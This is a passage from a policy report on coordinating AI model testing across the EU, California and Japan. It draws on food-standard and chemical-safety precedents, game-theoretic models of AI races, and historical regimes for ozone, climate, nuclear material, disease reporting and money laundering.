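| Confidentiality | Full report to officials, with a public summary if needed | Redactions for trade secrets and security | No general duty to disclose | The public version may omit what another regulator needs |

The developer's best plan is to design the test for the EU and reuse the evidence elsewhere. The laboratory would need enough time to test the model with and without its safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A one-week test could be lawful in California and still not convince the AI Office.

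The report format is the easiest to settle. The three jurisdictions could agree on a common core and let each add its own questions. Agreeing on a test method is harder, but the testing network has begun work on it. Competence and confidentiality need legal arrangements, because officials can't promise to accept an unfamiliar tester's work or share a company's secrets just because scientists agree on how to run the test.

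Accepting a test result would also mean something different in the EU, California and Japan. The EU's AI Office decides whether the evidence satisfies a legal duty. California mainly requires the developer to publish an honest account, and nobody has to approve the model before release. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no testing requirement and no penalties. Only the EU makes a formal judgement about the test, so mutual recognition between the three would cover little.

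Chemical safety offers a closer model than a full exchange of approvals. Since 1981, an OECD decision has required members to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories. Each country still draws its own conclusions from the data and may ban a chemical that its neighbour permits. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could test once, and the three jurisdictions could still reach different decisions. The OECD runs the voluntary Hiroshima framework, so it already has a forum where members could discuss such a rule.

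### Food standards and the beef hormones dispute

The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards, is the clearest precedent for voluntary, science-based standards gaining legal force. A commission of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, has developed it since 1963. Expert committees review the science, and member governments adopt the standards. For three decades, a country could ignore them without breaking any international rule.

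Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995 a trade treaty has attached consequences to departing from them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) was established that year with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS agreement. It requires members to base their rules on international standards where these exist, and names Codex as the source for food safety. A rule that conforms to Codex is presumed legal. A country may set a stricter rule, but must support it with scientific justification and a risk assessment.

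By July 1995 the EU had already banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. That month the Codex commission voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated five of the hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

They won, but on narrower grounds than they wanted. The panel that first heard the case held, in effect, that a rule "based on" Codex had to conform to it. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. It said countries have a right to choose a higher level of protection than Codex offers, and a government may rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. But it found that the EU had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment, because the EU's studies dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general and did not specifically address residues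 in meat from cattle treated to promote growth.

The ruling gave Codex weight, since the EU had to defend its departure from the standards before judges. It also gave the EU a reason to commission more research. But the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of trade a year. In 2009 the two sides reached a settlement that left the ban in place. The EU let in more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to phase out the tariffs.

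A similar AI agreement could presume that a developer's evaluation was adequate if it followed a shared method, but let governments ask for more if they could explain why. Existing trade law provides only part of this. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours international standards, but it covers goods, and much AI reaches customers as an online service. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, when the United States' refusal to approve new judges left it with too few members.

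Food standards also show that legal force can make scientific texts harder to agree on. Once Codex texts mattered in trade disputes, exporters and importers had more reason to fight over them. In 2012 the commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The AI testing network's ten members could agree on their first method document partly because nobody would lose a market by ignoring it. If a treaty gave that document the status of a Codex standard, the members would probably argue much longer over the next one, and countries outside the network would demand seats.

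### Does interoperability level rules down?

Critics of interoperability worry that companies will shop for the weakest rules. A simple model shows when they are right. Suppose that the strictness of rules could be scored, and that three jurisdictions score 8, 5 and 3. A company that sells in all three and needs separate approvals must meet the strictest rule:

max(8, 5, 3) = 8.

If each jurisdiction accepts any approval from the others without conditions, the company can get approval from the most lenient one:

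min(8, 5, 3) = 3.

The stricter governments would still have their laws, but those laws would have lost most of their effect on that company. The governments might then relax them to keep the approval work at home.

Most tools in use for AI do not work this way. A mapping, a template or a common test leaves each country's duties in place. Recognising testers changes who can run a test, but not what the test must show. Even an agreement to accept other countries' decisions can include a minimum standard. If the strictest jurisdiction recognised only approvals that scored at least 7, neither of the other two would qualify until it tightened its rules.

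A minimum standard protects people only if someone can stop recognizing another country's rules when they fall below it. The EU has done this with personal data. In 2015 and again in 2020, its highest court struck down arrangements that governments had approved for transferring data to the United States, because American law did not protect Europeans well enough.

Common rules can also raise standards of practice. A developer that must meet the EU's testing requirements may find it cheaper to run the same tests for every market. The American research centre CSET suggested that the code, as a minimum standard of practice, might indicate what other countries will come to expect.

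The objection applies more strongly to the way common standards are written. A committee that needs everyone's agreement may settle for what its least willing member will accept, and large companies can afford to send more experts than charities can. The European Ombudsman described a complaint about the transparency of the EU's standards work and the range of experts on its AI committee. Speeding up the work can make these problems worse. The law firm CMS reported that critics of the fast track said its smaller drafting group and compressed steps weakened the principle of consensus.

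The EU's code has a related weakness. It defines "best practice" as what the providers of the most powerful models accept, so if they all test poorly, poor testing could become the benchmark. The code partly guards against this by requiring elicitation to meet at least the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. To enforce that requirement, the AI Office needs staff who know the research well enough to tell a developer that the industry's usual method is out of date.

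## When better knowledge changes what states choose to do

Common tests, definitions and report formats can give two governments the same understanding of a danger. Each government's decision to hold back then depends on what it would gain by pressing ahead and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to check whether shared knowledge alone can produce restraint.

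### A race between two states

Suppose two states are developing a powerful new kind of AI, and each chooses between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets 3 points, which stand for wealth, security and whatever else its government values. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the cautious state gets 0. Each cell of the table shows the first state's payoff, then the second's.

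| | Second state is cautious | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First state races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious does not help, because each state gains by breaking it.

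With the danger included, both states also suffer an expected loss of pL if either one races, where p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the harm it does to each state, set here at 10 points. At p = 5% the expected loss is half a point, so a lone racer gets 3.5 and racing is still best. That remains true until p reaches 10%, when the expected loss cancels the lone racer's advantage. At p = 20%, both states lose an expected 2 points if either one races.

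| | Second state is cautious | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state is cautious | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| First state races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A state that expects the other to be cautious now does best by being cautious too, since it gets 3 from caution and 2 from racing. Mutual caution is therefore stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that faces a racer gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

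Each state's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. Let q be the probability a state assigns to the other being cautious. Caution is then worth 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, and racing is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, so caution is better only if q is above one half.

For other levels of danger, the condition is q > 1/(10p). At p = 50%, a state needs to think the other is more than 20% likely to be cautious. Even if racing were certain to end in catastrophe, the state would still need to think the other is more than 10% likely to be cautious.

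### What a finding about the danger can do

Suppose both governments believe that p is 5%, and a scientific panel then convinces them that it is 20%. Nobody has gained any power over them, but caution is now a sensible choice for a state that trusts the other. If each trusts the other, shared science would fully replace an authority that could order them to stop.

Better knowledge can also lead states to race. Suppose both states put the danger at 20%, trusted each other and held back, earning 3 points each. Researchers then establish that the danger is really 5%. This is good news, but it makes racing each state's best choice, and both end up with 0.5 points. A panel could not safely prevent this by withholding reassuring results, because governments that found out would stop believing its warnings.

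The two states may also disagree about p. If the first accepts 20% and the second believes 5%, the second will race. Knowing this, the first expects a payoff of −1 if it races and −2 if it doesn't, so it does better to race too. Nothing in the game makes their estimates converge, and a government that wants to race has a reason to claim a low one. If a panel honestly reports a range of 5% to 20%, each government can still act on the end it prefers.

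Even if two states agree that the risk is 20%, each still needs a reason to expect the other to be cautious, and an assessment of the danger does not provide one. One state could accept the whole report and still race because it suspects the other is racing in secret.

That conclusion assumes that the second racer adds no danger of its own. If each racer brought a separate 20% chance of catastrophe, two would bring 36%. A state facing a racer would then get −2 by holding back and −2.6 by joining in, so holding back would be best whatever the other state did, and neither would need assurance about the other. Scientists could therefore help a great deal by finding out whether the danger comes mainly from whichever developer gets there first or grows with every additional developer.

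If the states face the same choice every year and can see what the other did, they may restrain each other even at p = 5%, where knowing the danger is not enough to stop them from racing. A state that raced first would gain half a point that year but lose 2.5 points in every later year, once the other began racing in response.

### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether fear of a catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy chips for a common pool, with ten available at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger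 sum.

The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute. Ten groups played each version of the game.

| Version | Threshold (chips) | Loss per person | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Loss uncertain | 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
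| Threshold uncertain | 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four cut its probability to between 80% and 93%, but a computerised wheel then set the threshold above what they had contributed. Where the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than pledged.

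The difference comes from the prices. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, the last member can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the usual return of 5 cents, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

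The groups with an uncertain threshold had no dispute about the facts, since every member knew the threshold's range, the possible loss, and that 200 chips would make them safe. They proposed an average target of about 166 chips, higher than in the groups with a known threshold, and then gave less than half of that. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when everything was known.

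The same reasoning predicts how precise the science has to be. If the possible thresholds span w chips, an expensive chip is worth €15/w + €0.05 to its buyer. The chip costs €1, so it is worth buying only if w is 15.8 or less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, again with ten groups for each version.

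| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escape. The figures in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't independently confirm the earlier result.

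Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it further to 10 saved several. Scientists could therefore make steady progress for years without visibly changing what governments do. Still, a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

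Cooperation was easier in the experiments than in an AI race in some ways. The students were equals who gained nothing by outdoing each other, and the threshold certainly existed. Nobody knows whether AI has a sharp threshold of danger, let alone where it lies. Laws set exact thresholds of computing power, but crossing one doesn't automatically cause a disaster. Governments considering the worst risks of AI face conditions closer to those in the bottom row of the table than to those in the top row.

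They could also change the burden of caution. If the expensive chips had cost 50 cents, the tolerable range under the formula would have been 33 chips instead of 15.8. Research that makes restraint less burdensome, for example by finding safety methods that barely slow a developer down, could therefore partly substitute for research that locates the danger.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Governments also learn about each other's technology, and in some models this makes them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of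 causing a disaster for everyone.

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
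| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks, so the danger is greatest if both are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, a team with a comfortable lead can be careful, but two teams that are close both neglect safety. Full openness is more dangerous than secrecy in the top row and less dangerous in the bottom row.

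These figures assume that the highest score always wins, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that everyone already knows how dangerous each safety level is. The model therefore applies to knowledge of rivals, not to whether teams should learn more about the danger. It is more relevant to testing, because if government institutes published comparable scores for American and Chinese models, they would also be telling each government how close the race was.

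Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the better-performing state probably wins but may not. They call a race decisive when a small lead greatly increases a state's chance of winning. In their illustration, openness became more dangerous than secrecy only when their measure of decisiveness exceeded about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 a 95% chance. In less decisive races, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own strength, because skimping on safety gives too small an advantage even when the rivals are close.

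The historical examples offered in support of the model fit it unevenly. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they built quickly in response. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40. According to the model, discovering so large a gap should have calmed the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after officials knew of their mistake.

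A state can also offer knowledge in exchange for another state's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a model in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side would lose something by ending it. The shared science increases what the weaker state gains from restraint, whatever either state believes about the danger.

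### Learning and treaty participation

Accurate information can leave a group of countries worse off, because each country reacts to what the others do with it. A single decision-maker can't be made worse off this way, because it can always ignore the information. In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) studied how this affects a treaty.

In their model, identical countries decide whether to join an agreement and then whether to pollute. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 unit but does some damage to every country, including the polluter. Members do what is best for the group, while non-members always pollute. An agreement is stable at the smallest size at which members are better off if they all stop polluting. If it were any larger, a member could leave and pollute while still benefiting from the others' restraint. At the smallest size, the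 remaining members would start polluting again if one left, so nobody leaves.

Suppose there are 20 countries, and each unit of pollution does either 0.11 or 0.51 units of damage to each of them, with equal probability. Their formulas give these results.

| When countries learn the damage | Members | Average benefit of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 4 | 20.8 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 10 if it is low, 2 if it is high | 15.2 |
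| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | 9.2 |

Learning early raises the average membership from four to six but lowers the agreement's benefit by about a quarter. The benefit falls because fewer countries join when the damage proves to be high. Two members are then enough to make cleaning up worthwhile for both, so the other 18 countries stay out. Learning after joining is even worse in this example, although a larger agreement could also be stable if low damage were very likely.

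This pessimistic result depends on members being unable to punish outsiders, through trade restrictions or otherwise. It also assumes that members keep their word, which is much of what a binding institution is supposed to ensure. Finally, it requires a fairly large number of countries. With only two, neither can achieve anything without the other, so both join regardless of what they learn. The result is therefore less worrying for an agreement between the United States and China alone than for a treaty that also needs dozens of other countries.

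### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models of an AI race reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they start from different payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula leaves out catastrophe, so no discovery about the danger could change what the states do in the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each state 5 points if neither races, and gives a state 3 points if it races alone. This is an assurance game only because the paper assumes that a state gains less by winning the race alone than it would if neither raced.

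*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper varies the harm from losing control, measured relative to the value of winning safely, and calculates the points at which the states face a different type of game.

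For two equally capable states that each assign zero value to the other's victory, the formulas give two turning points. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, only mutual racing is stable. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable, as in the assurance game. Above 8.9 times, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. The turning points can be much lower when the winner of the race is harder to predict, as in one case the paper maps, where they are 0.8 and 2.2.

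If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the state behind may see a chance to gain ground and race. A finding that frightens both governments equally can therefore lead only one of them to slow down.

The calculation assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about how the American or Chinese government would weigh a catastrophe against a lead. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

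*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the reverse, that rivals deploy a dangerous system under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophe would be larger. In its model, the catastrophe strikes everyone, but the winner takes almost the entire prize. The worked example above has a little of the same logic, because a state whose rival is certain to race faces the expected loss whatever it does, so even a very large p gives it no reason to hold back.

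*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time, rather than choosing only once. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

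When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace in equilibrium. When it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, they can still keep to a safe pace, and always racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Faster safety research also makes a safe pace easier to sustain, because racing then adds less growth.

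Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, pacing then continues only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high, pacing continues regardless of the delay, and when the danger is low, it fails even if the delay is very short.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing a rival's progress often increases the danger. But teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they later see, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival for speeding up. Those firms stay cautious because they expect to notice a breach in time. Noticing a breach sooner would require access to models that companies still use only internally, which joint tests of models already on sale do not provide.

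## What other fields achieved with science alone and with binding rules

Models of an AI race depend on assumed payoffs, but other fields provide a historical record. In some, governments accepted the same science but had little power over one another, while in others they also created rules with consequences for violations. These cases don't cleanly isolate the effect of binding rules, because the fields also differ in who suffers the harm, what prevention costs and how easy it is to detect cheating.

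| Field | What governments agreed on | Power over those who do not cooperate | What changed | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone | Binding limits; trade bans on outsiders | About 99% of the controlled chemicals are gone | Affordable substitutes |
| Climate | Human emissions are warming the planet | Binding targets for some rich states from 2008; since 2015, a duty to set a target but not to meet it | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2025 | Growth in Asia pushed emissions up; cheap solar power slowed the rise |
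| Nuclear material | How much material a bomb needs | Inspections; referral to the UN Security Council | Nine states have nuclear weapons; in 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | American alliances and pressure; cost |
| Disease outbreaks | Which events could spread across borders | A duty to notify within 24 hours, with no penalty | Slow and incomplete information in early 2020 | Weak health systems; fear of travel bans |
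| Money laundering | 40 recommendations | No treaty, but a public list that banks act on | Countries with satisfactory rules rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022 | National laws; American and European pressure |

### Ozone

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Governments first agreed on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which asked them to cooperate on research but contained no substantive obligations, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance*. Two years later they signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by 2000. They signed before the evidence was complete, while research aircraft were still making the flights that tied the hole over Antarctica to chlorine.

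The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets its parties tighten its limits without a new treaty. Under the current text, expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. Any proposal to change a limit must reach all the parties at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change. That majority must include most of the voting developing countries to which the treaty gives extra time, and most of the other voting countries. The new limit normally takes effect six months after official notice, and it binds even the countries that voted against it.

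If 120 developing countries and 45 others voted, for example, a change would need 110 votes, including at least 61 from the first group and 23 from the second. Neither group could impose a limit on the other. Until the parties amended it in London in 1990, the rule favoured the largest users of the chemicals, because the majority instead had to represent at least half of total consumption, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

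The parties have used the procedure to go much further than they first promised. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996. The 1992 changes, which the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all parties, took effect within a year.

The shortcut works only for chemicals already on the treaty's list. To add others, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In Kigali in 2016, they agreed on an amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. By 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026).

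The treaty also gave countries more reason to join. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, so as more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade CFCs with. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and a fund financed by richer members covered their agreed additional costs. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. That is 28% less, and well below the minimum of $1.23 billion that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated was needed.

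Scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica if the policies in place in 2022 continued, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories turn into other products may delay this recovery. Negotiators allowed the exemption because they assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% and estimated that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. Production for this purpose rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Even with this evidence, the parties still have to agree to close the loophole.

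Scientists have also detected violations from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen although no country declared any new production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* concluded that the effect on the ozone hole up to then was probably very small, but continued production for insulating foam could have delayed its recovery by about two years.

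Critics give the treaty less credit for this. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites research concluding that the treaty mainly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and adds that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. The objection is strong against the original 50% target, but it explains less well why the limit fell to zero or why poorer countries with growing demand for refrigerators followed. However, companies had developed substitutes by then, and nobody can say how much the voting procedure would have achieved without them.

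### Climate

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments have approved the summaries of its reports ever since. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to roughly 38 billion in 2025.

The United States took opposite positions on ozone and climate. President Reagan welcomed the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate had approved unanimously. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, saying it would seriously harm the American economy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2008) attributes the difference to how the United States saw its own costs and benefits. Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases, as Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Both governments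 had access to the same science, so science alone cannot explain why each was more willing to act on one problem than the other.

The harm from climate change is also distributed differently from the harm from ozone depletion. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) explains that the heaviest emitters per person are mostly rich countries far from the equator, while the worst effects of warming are likely in poorer countries nearer to it. The emitters therefore have less reason to act for their own sake. Protecting the ozone layer was worth so much more than it cost that rich countries could pay poorer ones not to build new industries around the harmful chemicals.

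Climate policy is strong evidence that agreement on the facts is not enough. It is much weaker evidence that binding rules would have worked, because the Kyoto Protocol was binding. It set legal targets for richer countries, and a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. But a country could avoid this by declining to take part in the next period. Canada, far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. The United States never joined, and China and India had no targets.

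Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a target but chooses the number itself and has no legal duty to achieve it. UN estimates of warming by 2100 under existing policies have since fallen from 3–3.5°C to a little under 3°C. The agreement may have helped. Solar panels also helped by becoming about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, partly because national governments had subsidised them.

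### Nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The inspectors use a common measure based on physics. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. It plans inspections to have a good chance of detecting a state that diverts that much.

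This system failed in Iraq because inspectors mainly checked what governments declared. They visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and found the material in order, while Iraqi scientists were secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere on the site and at other sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them far wider powers. They also found that Iraq had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments had promised to control such exports.

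In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires states to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit undeclared locations, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but each had to agree first. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

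The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Chayes and Chayes report that in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end projects that could have produced plutonium. Both depended on American protection. Inspectors could tell other governments that something was wrong, but the pressure to stop came mostly from powerful states.

### Disease outbreaks

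The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties, nearly every country. Governments rewrote them after the SARS epidemic of 2003, which China had at first concealed. A state must now assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it might become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. It has no right to enter the country and cannot punish a state that stays silent.

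These duties worked badly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China answered on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but it remained unpublished until 11 January, when one team released it without official permission.

Better information would have solved only part of the problem. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but many governments still did little in February, which an independent review panel later called a lost month. Many others closed their borders against the WHO's advice, and the WHO could not make them reopen.

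A country that obeys the rules may even suffer for it. When scientists in South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. Under the regulations, governments are supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but nobody compensated South Africa. This gives a government that finds the next variant a reason to delay reporting it, however well it understands the science.

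In 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert for pandemics, a mechanism to help poorer countries find money, and a committee to oversee implementation. Under the new text, the committee is expressly non-punitive and may only advise and assist. The amendments took effect in September 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began, and the United States rejected them.

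### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the strongest example of rules that bind countries without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989, without a founding treaty, to fight money laundering. FATF has about 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories have committed to follow its 40 recommendations, which have no legal force of their own.

Compliance checks begin with peer review. Experts from other governments read a country's laws, visit the country, and rate both its rules and how well they work. A country with serious failings usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, FATF may put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of action and deadlines. In the worst cases, FATF asks all countries to take protective measures, such as restricting financial dealings with the country.

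South Africa amended several laws in December 2022, hoping to avoid FATF's list. FATF added the country anyway in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after it had completed 22 actions. Earlier lists were just as effective. In 2000 and 2001, FATF named 23 countries and territories, including Israel and Russia, as uncooperative, and by 2006 all of them had changed enough to be removed.

The list works because banks are wary of customers from the countries on it. Most international payments pass through accounts at large banks in a few financial centres, especially New York. The laws there require banks to examine risky transactions closely, and American regulators have fined banks billions of dollars for failing to do so. When FATF lists a country, foreign banks ask its banks and companies more questions, charge them more or drop them as customers. In a 2021 working paper for the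 International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

FATF's power therefore comes from national laws and from access to the dollar. It shows that an international body can get countries to change their laws without a treaty, but this depends on regulators who can fine banks without their consent. Without those regulators, being on FATF's list would mostly cause a country embarrassment.

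That source of power also makes the system unequal. Most of the countries subject to the lists are not members of FATF, although many belong to its regional partner bodies. In 2016 FATF's reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on finding out who really owns companies, but FATF has never listed it. FATF would struggle to threaten the United States with exclusion from the dollar system, because the United States runs it.

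Better compliance also doesn't prove that crime has fallen. FATF's own 2022 review found that countries had improved their laws much more than their results. A government can pass a law to get off a list and then rarely prosecute anyone under it.

### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

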